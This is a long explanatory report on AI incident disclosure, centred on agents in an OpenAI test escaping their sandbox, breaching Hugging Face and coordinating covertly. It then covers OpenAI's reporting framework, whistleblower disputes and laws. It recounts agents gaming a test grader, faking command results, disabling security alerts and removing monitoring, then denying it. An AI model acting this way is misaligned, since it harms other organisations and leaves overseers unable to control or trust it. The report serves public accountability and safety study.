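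In two of the five cases, outsiders were able to speak first because the agents had left traces on systems that OpenAI didn't control. But traces are useful only if somebody looks at them. Hugging Face uses AI to sort through its security alerts, and it analysed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack in hours. Hardly anybody was editing the wiki, and its case came out because researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history. A small organisation with no security staff might never learn that a company's agents had been in its systems unless the company told it.

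### What OpenAI saw before the attack

OpenAI tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated environments with little or no internet access. These agents could install software through Artifactory, a storage service that OpenAI hosted itself. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found the note and left their own, turning the service into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw some of the forbidden internet access.

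Agents were already using Hugging Face by then. They had found users' access tokens exposed online, and on 26 May they used some to create a repository and a small web relay on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this led to the attack in July.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. The staff who responded traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

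A week later the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline. On 5 July OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The staff rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July. Early the next day agents got back on the internet through a different flaw, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's systems.

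OpenAI's responders identified the message board on 27 June, but the company says that in early July the board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". If the news never reached those leaders, this was structural secrecy. A company would probably also prefer this explanation, because poor communication sounds better than a leader who understood the risk and restarted the tests anyway. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that with hindsight some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

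Those signals are easier to read in hindsight. Port scans and broken servers are ordinary events in a company that tests hacking tools, and the responders on 27 June had found an explanation that fitted the test. OpenAI's decision to restart the tests two days after the discovery of 5 July is harder to excuse in this way, because by then it knew that its agents had seized control of a service meant to contain them.

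### Identifying the attacker

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they notified Hugging Face.

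Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up. In its investigation, it had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account, but neither company could make sense of its evidence without the other's.

Agents first entered Hugging Face's systems ten days before OpenAI's public announcement. OpenAI did not notice for about eight of those days, then spent about a day investigating and another preparing to tell the public. A rule requiring it to announce a breach as soon as it understood what had happened would have brought the announcement forward by about a day, while better monitoring could have brought it forward by more than a week. Better monitoring would also have helped the company itself, because on 19 July agents used material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems.

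OpenAI's first statement was quick but incomplete. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test, and that one of them was "pre-release". A week later it added that this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that agents had also used four accounts on four other services. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. When The Record published the story, it wasn't clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

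Others in the industry wanted more. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident on 23 July, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the company promised a technical report after its review. It gave some details in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published the full report three weeks later.

Hugging Face also revised its account, replacing a strong claim that the agents were after answers with a more cautious one. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends such changes on the grounds that a dated correction, unlike a silent edit, lets readers see what a company knew and when. That seems right for facts the companies were still learning. But it doesn't apply to the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which OpenAI's staff had investigated at the time and which the statement of 21 July left out. Perhaps, after one day's work,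 nobody had connected them to Hugging Face. But they were the most embarrassing part of the story, and the updates of 28 and 29 July didn't mention them either.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let two research organisations that study risks from advanced AI, METR and Redwood Research, work on its premises. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days there, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

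*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they were working together on ways to fool the program that scored the test. The attack seems to have grown mainly out of attempts to learn how that program worked. This contradicts OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents wanted the answers.

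The investigators could check this part of the story fairly well. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They objected that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back to work with a fuller one. To test the new set, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

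Some of the evidence was less reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the results of some commands. Every fake the investigators found was a small test, but a more skilful one would be harder to find. The three investigators also couldn't read everything themselves, since a single transcript could be as long as a shelf of books. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the assistants lying, but aren't confident that they would have. They also couldn't question the main model involved in the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

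OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the design of the test had contributed. None of the seven covered what OpenAI's staff knew, or when. The company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem were out of scope.

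As a result, nobody outside OpenAI has tested its explanation for the delay. The team that saw forbidden internet access did so in late May, outside the agreed dates. The on-call decision of 27 June falls within those dates, but it isn't an action by an agent, so none of the questions covered it.

Quinn Emanuel's investigation of Cruise had nearly the opposite strengths to METR and Redwood's. Cruise was paying the firm, but the firm could read employees' messages and so establish what Cruise's leaders knew and when. METR and Redwood were more independent and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers about what the agents had done. An investigator as independent as METR, with the kind of access to internal documents that Quinn Emanuel had, could settle most of what is still disputed about Hugging Face.

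OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' text, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. In return, the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important. They mark one such gap in a passage on how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, and state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing apart from the gaps they mark. In Pozen's terms, this keeps the secret shallow, because readers know where information is missing even though they don't know what it is.

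The investigators also worried that a damaging report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. Any investigator who needs a company's permission to enter has the same problem. METR has also said that a fuller inquiry would examine questions such as whether particular training had produced the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

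### Telling the causes of delay apart

A company may be late to report an incident because it hasn't noticed it, is still finding out what happened, is following advice from its lawyers or security staff to wait, or wants to keep the matter quiet. Outsiders can't tell these reasons apart until somebody establishes when the company knew.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI noticed pieces of the break-in at Hugging Face but failed to see what they meant. It told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. Its inquiry of 17 July also suggests that it didn't yet suspect its own agents, and Hugging Face could have contradicted that date if it were false.

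The investigation and security caution explain some of the wait for details between 21 July and 26 August. A full description of Artifactory's flaws would have helped other attackers until JFrog had fixed them. That was a good reason to withhold how the agents got out, but OpenAI still announced on 21 July that they had. Security caution doesn't explain why OpenAI took longer to mention the earlier alerts, since it could have said it had received them without describing any flaw.

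Of these cases, the wiki incident has the best evidence of concealment. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks and said nothing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes OpenAI's public response that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

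The Next Web points out in OpenAI's defence that the European code of practice the company had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit either category. So OpenAI may have had no clear duty to report it. But OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack the day after discovering it, though no standard required it to. The most obvious difference is that Hugging Face had already made that attack public, whereas nobody outside OpenAI had yet noticed the wiki. OpenAI's leaders may also have thought the wiki too trivial to mention, or may have been waiting to publish it with other cases, and their messages from August would show which.

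Anthropic's case looks more like a failure to notice. The breaches dated back to April, and the company learned of them in July and disclosed them on 30 July. It was the first to disclose them, so it can't have been reacting to an outsider's announcement of them, although OpenAI's trouble that month gave every AI company a reason to check its own records. The date Anthropic told the three organisations would reveal more about its conduct than the date it told the press.

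Nobody can place the government website case in any of these categories without knowing when OpenAI found out about it. OpenAI disclosed the case before anyone else did, which is slight evidence against concealment. But it did so three weeks after outsiders had exposed the wiki case, when being caught a second time would have hurt it more than disclosing.

### A timetable for reporting

On 16 September OpenAI published the standard it had promised. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers misalignment, which means that a model acts against the values or goals its developers intended. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then place it on one of three tracks:

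- OpenAI will report a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days.
- It will report one that needs a minor investigation within twelve.
- A larger investigation, which will generally mean a complex case involving other organisations, may take longer.

OpenAI may issue a first notice before it has finished investigating. Legal duties, security, and the need to give other companies time to fix their software can delay the release of details. An employee who wants to disclose a case and is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

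OpenAI says the framework favours openness even when nobody is sure how much an incident matters. That would have helped with the wiki, if OpenAI's leaders kept quiet because they thought it was minor. It might also have helped in May. If someone on the team that saw the forbidden internet access on about 26 May had flagged it, and the reviewers had chosen the twelve-day track, OpenAI would have published by 11 June, a month before the attack. Hugging Face's security staff might then have read that OpenAI's agents were getting onto the internet and wondered which sites they were reaching.

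The timetable is weakest for cases that harm outsiders, who have the strongest claim to be told but the least certain deadline. Both the wiki and the Hugging Face attack involved other organisations, so both would probably have gone on the slowest track. The slower track has a practical purpose, because OpenAI can't responsibly publish the details of another company's unfixed security hole. But a separate promise to notify an affected organisation within a day or two, whatever happened to the public report, would fix much of this problem, and OpenAI did notify one that quickly on 20 July.

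The leaders who hear an overruled employee's appeal may also have the most to lose from disclosure. In the wiki case, if Reuters is right, those leaders already knew. An appeal to the board's safety committee or an outside body would be a better check on them.

OpenAI published six cases with the framework. In one, a model searched public code for other people's leaged access keys, used one while looking for a company's earnings, and made up the figures when it still couldn't find them. In another, agents uploaded a workbook to public file-sharing sites despite instructions to use only local files. Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*, notes that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs, so outsiders would have had little chance of discovering most of them. OpenAI accepted some avoidable embarrassment by publishing them, which is the best evidence so far that it takes the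 framework seriously.

The dates of these cases also suggest that such behaviour can go unnoticed for months. OpenAI says it observed all six in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin report that one of the uploads to a public website happened in October 2025. If both are right, more than four months passed before OpenAI noticed that upload.

Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that models had improved faster than the company expected and that it had lacked adequate internal controls. Many security experts put more weight on the lack of controls and think basic precautions could have prevented many of these incidents. Chen also said that no industry-wide framework sets explicit standards for disclosure, so OpenAI was acting voluntarily. Without a common standard, it is hard to compare companies by counting the incidents they publish, a problem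 that also affected the nurses' error reports in Edmondson's study. Anthropic followed its July announcement by disclosing a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters, but a company that announces nothing may have safer agents, worse monitoring or stricter limits on what it discloses.

On 20 October OpenAI reported two more cases, both from inside the company. On 3 October an employee told an agent not to send any messages about its task, and the agent switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Three days later an agent moving a program to a new system removed the monitoring software, then told the user it hadn't. According to *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026), OpenAI listed no outside party as affected and said it didn't "yet have a satisfying explanation".

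The report came out 12 weekdays after the first incident and 10 after the second. Both cases would meet the twelve-day limit but miss the six-day one. Neither Engadget nor Ghaffary mentions which track OpenAI used, or whether it was applying the framework.

These two cases bear more on whether harm is noticed than on whether it is reported, because OpenAI's plan for catching another incident like the Hugging Face one depends on monitoring. Since July, OpenAI has expanded a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of deception or attempts to get round security, and it aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. On 27 June the on-call staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule would have required them to have a reason to let it run.

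OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI built the system itself, and it made the estimate after everyone knew what to look for. The estimate also holds only if the monitor is still running. On 6 October the user had an agent's assurance that the monitor was running, so they had no reason to flag anything.

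## What happens to AI company staff who share safety information?

A company's monitoring misses some of what its AI agents do, and the public sees only part of what it catches, so outsiders depend on employees to speak up. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose a lot of money for speaking up. The company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused, or who signed and later broke the promise, risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

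The agreement also forbade departing employees to mention it, so it was a deep secret until its terms became public. Someone deciding how much to worry about OpenAI might have noticed that few former employees criticised the company, but not known that they had a financial reason to keep quiet.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later argued against building powerful AI in secret, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. The press published the terms in May 2024, and OpenAI withdrew them. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and didn't intend to, according to VCPost's *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning* (2024). But a threat can deter people even if nobody carries it out. If someone with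 $2 million at stake thought there was a 5% chance that OpenAI would enforce the clause, giving one critical interview carried an expected loss of $100,000.

An agreement covering only technical secrets would have been easier to defend, because competitors could use those secrets, whereas a ban on criticism mostly protects a company from embarrassment.

### Alleged leaks and the "right to warn"

In April 2024, shortly before the exit terms became public, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner had worked on how people might control AI more capable than themselves, and was an ally of OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever,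 who had joined a failed attempt to remove Altman. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes the dismissals as following an internal power struggle.

Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also says the document was a pretext and that OpenAI's real objection was to his taking security concerns to its board, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Even if he broke a rule, he could be right about the motive, because if many employees share drafts with outside colleagues, a company can choose which of them to punish for other reasons.

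That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop using vested pay to punish such criticism;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
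- let staff discuss risks openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already dropped its ban on criticism. Companies will find the publication of confidential information hardest to tolerate, because an employee may misjudge a risk and a published secret can't be taken back. If employees who publish such information aren't protected, though, a company could set up reporting channels and ignore the reports. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle in which executives lose interest in a safety team and its funding shrinks. Some of its members then speak out, and the company responds by disbanding the team in a reorganisation.

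The signatories also had little legal protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that the risks these employees feared weren't illegal yet.

Even when a law applies, retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

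### Three researchers and a suspected leak

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Wang coined the term "pacing", which more than a thousand AI company employees adopted in their statement that summer.

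All three had argued for keeping models' reasoning readable. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Staff read these steps to find out why an agent misbehaved, and OpenAI's researchers used them to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A model that did more of its reasoning without writing it down might be more capable but harder to check.

In the summer of 2026 Balesni wrote a proposal for companies to agree not to build such models. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist and one of the outside investigators of the attack. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

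On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". The company nevertheless began looking for a leak. Security staff questioned several employees and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to the Wall Street Journal's investigation, carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

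Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. The three researchers say they never gave any to anyone outside the company.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job | Signal wasn't an approved channel, but using it wasn't the only reason |
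| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and removed sensitive details | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

On 8 October the three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking to safety organisations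 elsewhere. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. They said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns, and agreed that preserving the ability to monitor models required a commitment from the whole industry. The company also told National Public Radio that the three had broken its policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

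### Why outsiders can't settle the dispute

OpenAI has not published its investigation or identified the information it says the researchers mishandled. The three say it never gave them a written explanation. Some of the evidence may be permanently lost because the messages disappeared. That could hurt the researchers as much as the company if those messages would have cleared them.

In OpenAI's favour, the three had criticised the company or its technology in public while they still worked there. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and that he was very happy he could say so. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. A company that punished all public dissent would probably not have kept them on. But these posts are weaker evidence of how OpenAI treats employees who help outsiders examine its systems, because that help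 can reveal far more than a general complaint.

Employers also have reasons not to explain a dismissal in public, such as protecting the former employee's privacy and avoiding a defamation suit. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI might have good reasons it can't share, although he says most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. In the unravelling argument, silence counts as bad news only if speaking has no drawbacks. Explaining a dismissal does have drawbacks, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that it has no case.

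But privacy can't explain why OpenAI would withhold the details from the researchers themselves. Balesni, who considered the stated reason a pretext, invited the company to write to them directly and predicted that it wouldn't. A lawyer expecting a lawsuit might still advise OpenAI to put as little as possible in writing.

The choice of people doesn't show the company's motive either. Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside evaluators unusually often. A company that wanted to discourage such contact would pick people like them, but an honest investigation into breaches of the rules on outside contact might also lead to them, since they had more chances than most to break them.

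It would be more informative to know what happened to the other employees security staff questioned. The researchers' account would look much stronger if some of them had never criticised the company and kept their jobs despite sending similar messages on Signal. OpenAI's account would look much stronger if it had also dismissed uncritical employees for the same conduct. Both accounts may be incomplete. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports Balesni as saying that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

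Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October asking what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November, but individual members can't compel an answer the way a committee with subpoena power can. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a long list of technology investigations that incoming committee chairs have promised.

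### What may an employee tell an evaluator?

An evaluator inside a company needs employees to volunteer information nobody thought to ask for. But the company has a fair reason to limit what they say, because an evaluator who works with several companies could reveal one company's valuable design to another, even by accident. The same fact can be both a trade secret and a safety warning, as when a new design hides a model's reasoning. This may be why the dispute at OpenAI became so bitter.

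Unclear rules make this worse. Suppose an employee could tell an evaluator about ten matters, numbered from least to most sensitive, and the company permits the first six. She doesn't know the limit and thinks it is equally likely to be four, five, six, seven or eight. Sharing a permitted matter is worth 1 to her, and sharing a forbidden one would get her fired, which she counts as a loss of 20. She will share a matter only if the chance that it is forbidden is below 1 in 21. She sees a one-in-five chance that matter five is forbidden, so she stops at four. The evaluator never hears about matters five and six, although the company permits her to share them.

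If she expected only a reprimand, and rated that penalty at 3, she would accept any risk below one in four and share matter five as well. A bolder colleague who rates the penalty at 0.5 would accept any risk below two in three. He would also share matter seven, which the company forbids, because he puts the chance that it's off limits at only three in five. The company's vague rule has therefore encouraged a reckless employee to share forbidden information, while a careful one stays silent.

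OpenAI's research leaders promised on 9 October to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If employees believed that promise, it would have the same effect as the reprimand in the example. Employees who think the three researchers made good-faith mistakes, or no mistakes at all, are unlikely to believe it.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, but such fear would be a reasonable response to unexplained dismissals. METR could look for signs of it by comparing how often OpenAI's staff approached its evaluators before and after October. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

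Anthropic set a clearer rule in October, when it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal systems. It told employees to share information with METR, except for certain categories that it thought especially likely to leak, including model architectures. A cautious employee can follow that rule without guessing what she may share, but it would stop her from explaining a new architecture that hides a model's reasoning. METR might notice that the model had begun to write down less of its reasoning without learning why.

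### Warnings that executives heard

Other OpenAI employees kept their jobs but couldn't get executives to act. On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported that two of them had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report, carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI introduced no extra security measures.

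The headline there and The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) both use the word "ignored", which isn't quite accurate. The executives heard the objection, answered it and overruled it, as Morton Thiokol's managers did before the Challenger launch. OpenAI has said that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't know about the agents' message board. That may be true, but top executives did know that two employees considered the monitoring inadequate. The emails don't show that anyone foresaw agents attacking another company. More monitoring might not have stopped the attack, but OpenAI's new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead in a later test, which gives some reason to think more monitoring would have stopped it.

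OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" and had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported. But some of those researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of bugs that had let them read employees' internal communications.

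The House Democrats who wrote to Altman in October also complained that Congress had learned about the employees' warnings from a newspaper rather than from OpenAI. The company had not mentioned the warnings on 31 August, when it answered an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the Texas representative who led the October letter.

David Robinson resigned around the time of the three dismissals. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In the essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that new rules or laws wouldn't be enough without a change of culture. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection against human error. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he had met at OpenAI had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

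He also wanted new science before anyone built significantly more capable systems, because nobody yet knew how to ensure that a model makes safe choices when people aren't watching. Mowshowitz agrees about the culture but thinks even the culture Robinson wants would not be enough for AI much more capable than people.

Hiring experts from other industries would not be enough. Boeing had many aircraft safety experts, and its pilots still kept MCAS out of the training group's report. Robinson's point about layers is stronger because layers don't depend on every executive deciding correctly. If someone not responsible for the product schedule had been able to delay the tests, the two employees could have taken their worry about monitoring to that person when the executives said no.

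Robinson could publish his criticism partly because OpenAI had changed its exit terms. Under the agreement OpenAI used before May 2024, he could have lost his vested equity for publishing an essay like this.

### Whistleblower law for AI

California's SB 53 and the European Union's rules, both in force, are meant to protect AI employees who report dangers. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is also meant to protect them, but it is still a bill in Congress.

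| | California: SB 53 | EU: whistleblower directive and AI Act | US: AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force for breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Pending in November 2026; expires on 3 January 2027 unless enacted |
| Who is covered | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
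| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a specific danger |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The employer, a national authority or the EU's AI Office; the public in limited cases | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or a manager or investigator inside the company |

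SB 53 partly addresses the complaint in the Right to Warn letter, because it protects warnings about a danger that isn't illegal. But the danger must meet the high threshold of a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who wanted to report the agents' takeover of the German wiki would struggle to meet that threshold. The law also doesn't cover most of a company's staff, so a recruiter or salesperson who came across an alarming document would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

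It does give employees a way to raise concerns when their managers overrule them. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the two employees who warned about monitoring had used such a channel, the board should have heard about their warning.

The EU's rules cover many more people but fewer subjects, since a worker must reasonably believe that someone has broken or is likely to break the law. In November 2025, the AI Office opened a reporting tool that accepts anonymous messages in any official EU language. A whistleblower may go public if official reports get no proper response in time, or if there is an obvious and imminent danger. Someone employed in San Francisco could send the office a report, but European law probably wouldn't protect her from dismissal.

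Both laws make it easier to prove retaliation. In California, an employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Under the EU directive, once a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the two weren't connected.

METR and Redwood are private organisations, so they aren't on any of these lists. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for the way he talked to METR, SB 53 would probably not protect that conversation. It might protect the concerns he raised inside OpenAI, if they met the threshold, and a court would then have to decide which of the two led to his dismissal. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) criticises OpenAI for promising to share information with evaluators and then firing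 people for allegedly doing so. A law could address this by adding approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients and requiring them to keep trade secrets confidential.

The federal bill would go further than SB 53 by covering contractors, former staff and employees outside safety teams. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it expires with this Congress in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Senate where Grassley's party no longer controls the committees.

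California's protections could also change. For three years, a separate package of federal bills would override state laws on how developers build AI models. The office of Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the package, says federal rules would replace California's frontier safety law, SB 53 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The final wording would determine whether employees lose that law's protection against retaliation.

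## When does secrecy protect people or help them speak honestly?

An employee who warns of a dangerous flaw in an AI model may have to explain how to exploit it. If she tells a regulator, the company may have time to fix the flaw, but if she posts her report online, an attacker may exploit the flaw first. Keeping the report secret for a while protects the public. Secrecy can also help the people doing the work, who may try out ideas in private that they wouldn't risk raising in front of a boss or a journalist.

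### True information that can do harm

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, the general idea is dangerous because a capable person can work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a dangerous possibility that was already public.

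The published genome of the 1918 influenza virus is an example of a data hazard. The virus killed more than 50 million people, by the estimate Bostrom gives. When he wrote, machines that build DNA from such sequences were improving and becoming easier to obtain. An attacker with the right skills could use the genome instead of having to get hold of the virus. But researchers can also use it to develop vaccines and treatments.

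Attention matters because an attacker has to choose among many ways to do harm. Gregory Lewis, who works on biological risks, says al-Qaeda began exploring biological weapons after learning that the United States was worried about them. Trying to hide something can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

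Bostrom lists information hazards but doesn't estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of information. He thinks the best response is often to do nothing, because ignorance can be more dangerous than knowledge. So a team that calls a secret an information hazard still has to justify it by explaining who could misuse the information, how much it would help them, and who else needs it.

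### What a lead in AI is worth

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) treats openness as several separate choices. A developer can be open about its code, its scientific ideas, its safety methods, what its systems can do, or its goals and plans. Bostrom gives the software for autonomous weapons as an example of code that nobody should publish, because an attacker who copied it could skip much of the work of building such weapons. He hadn't heard anybody call for its release.

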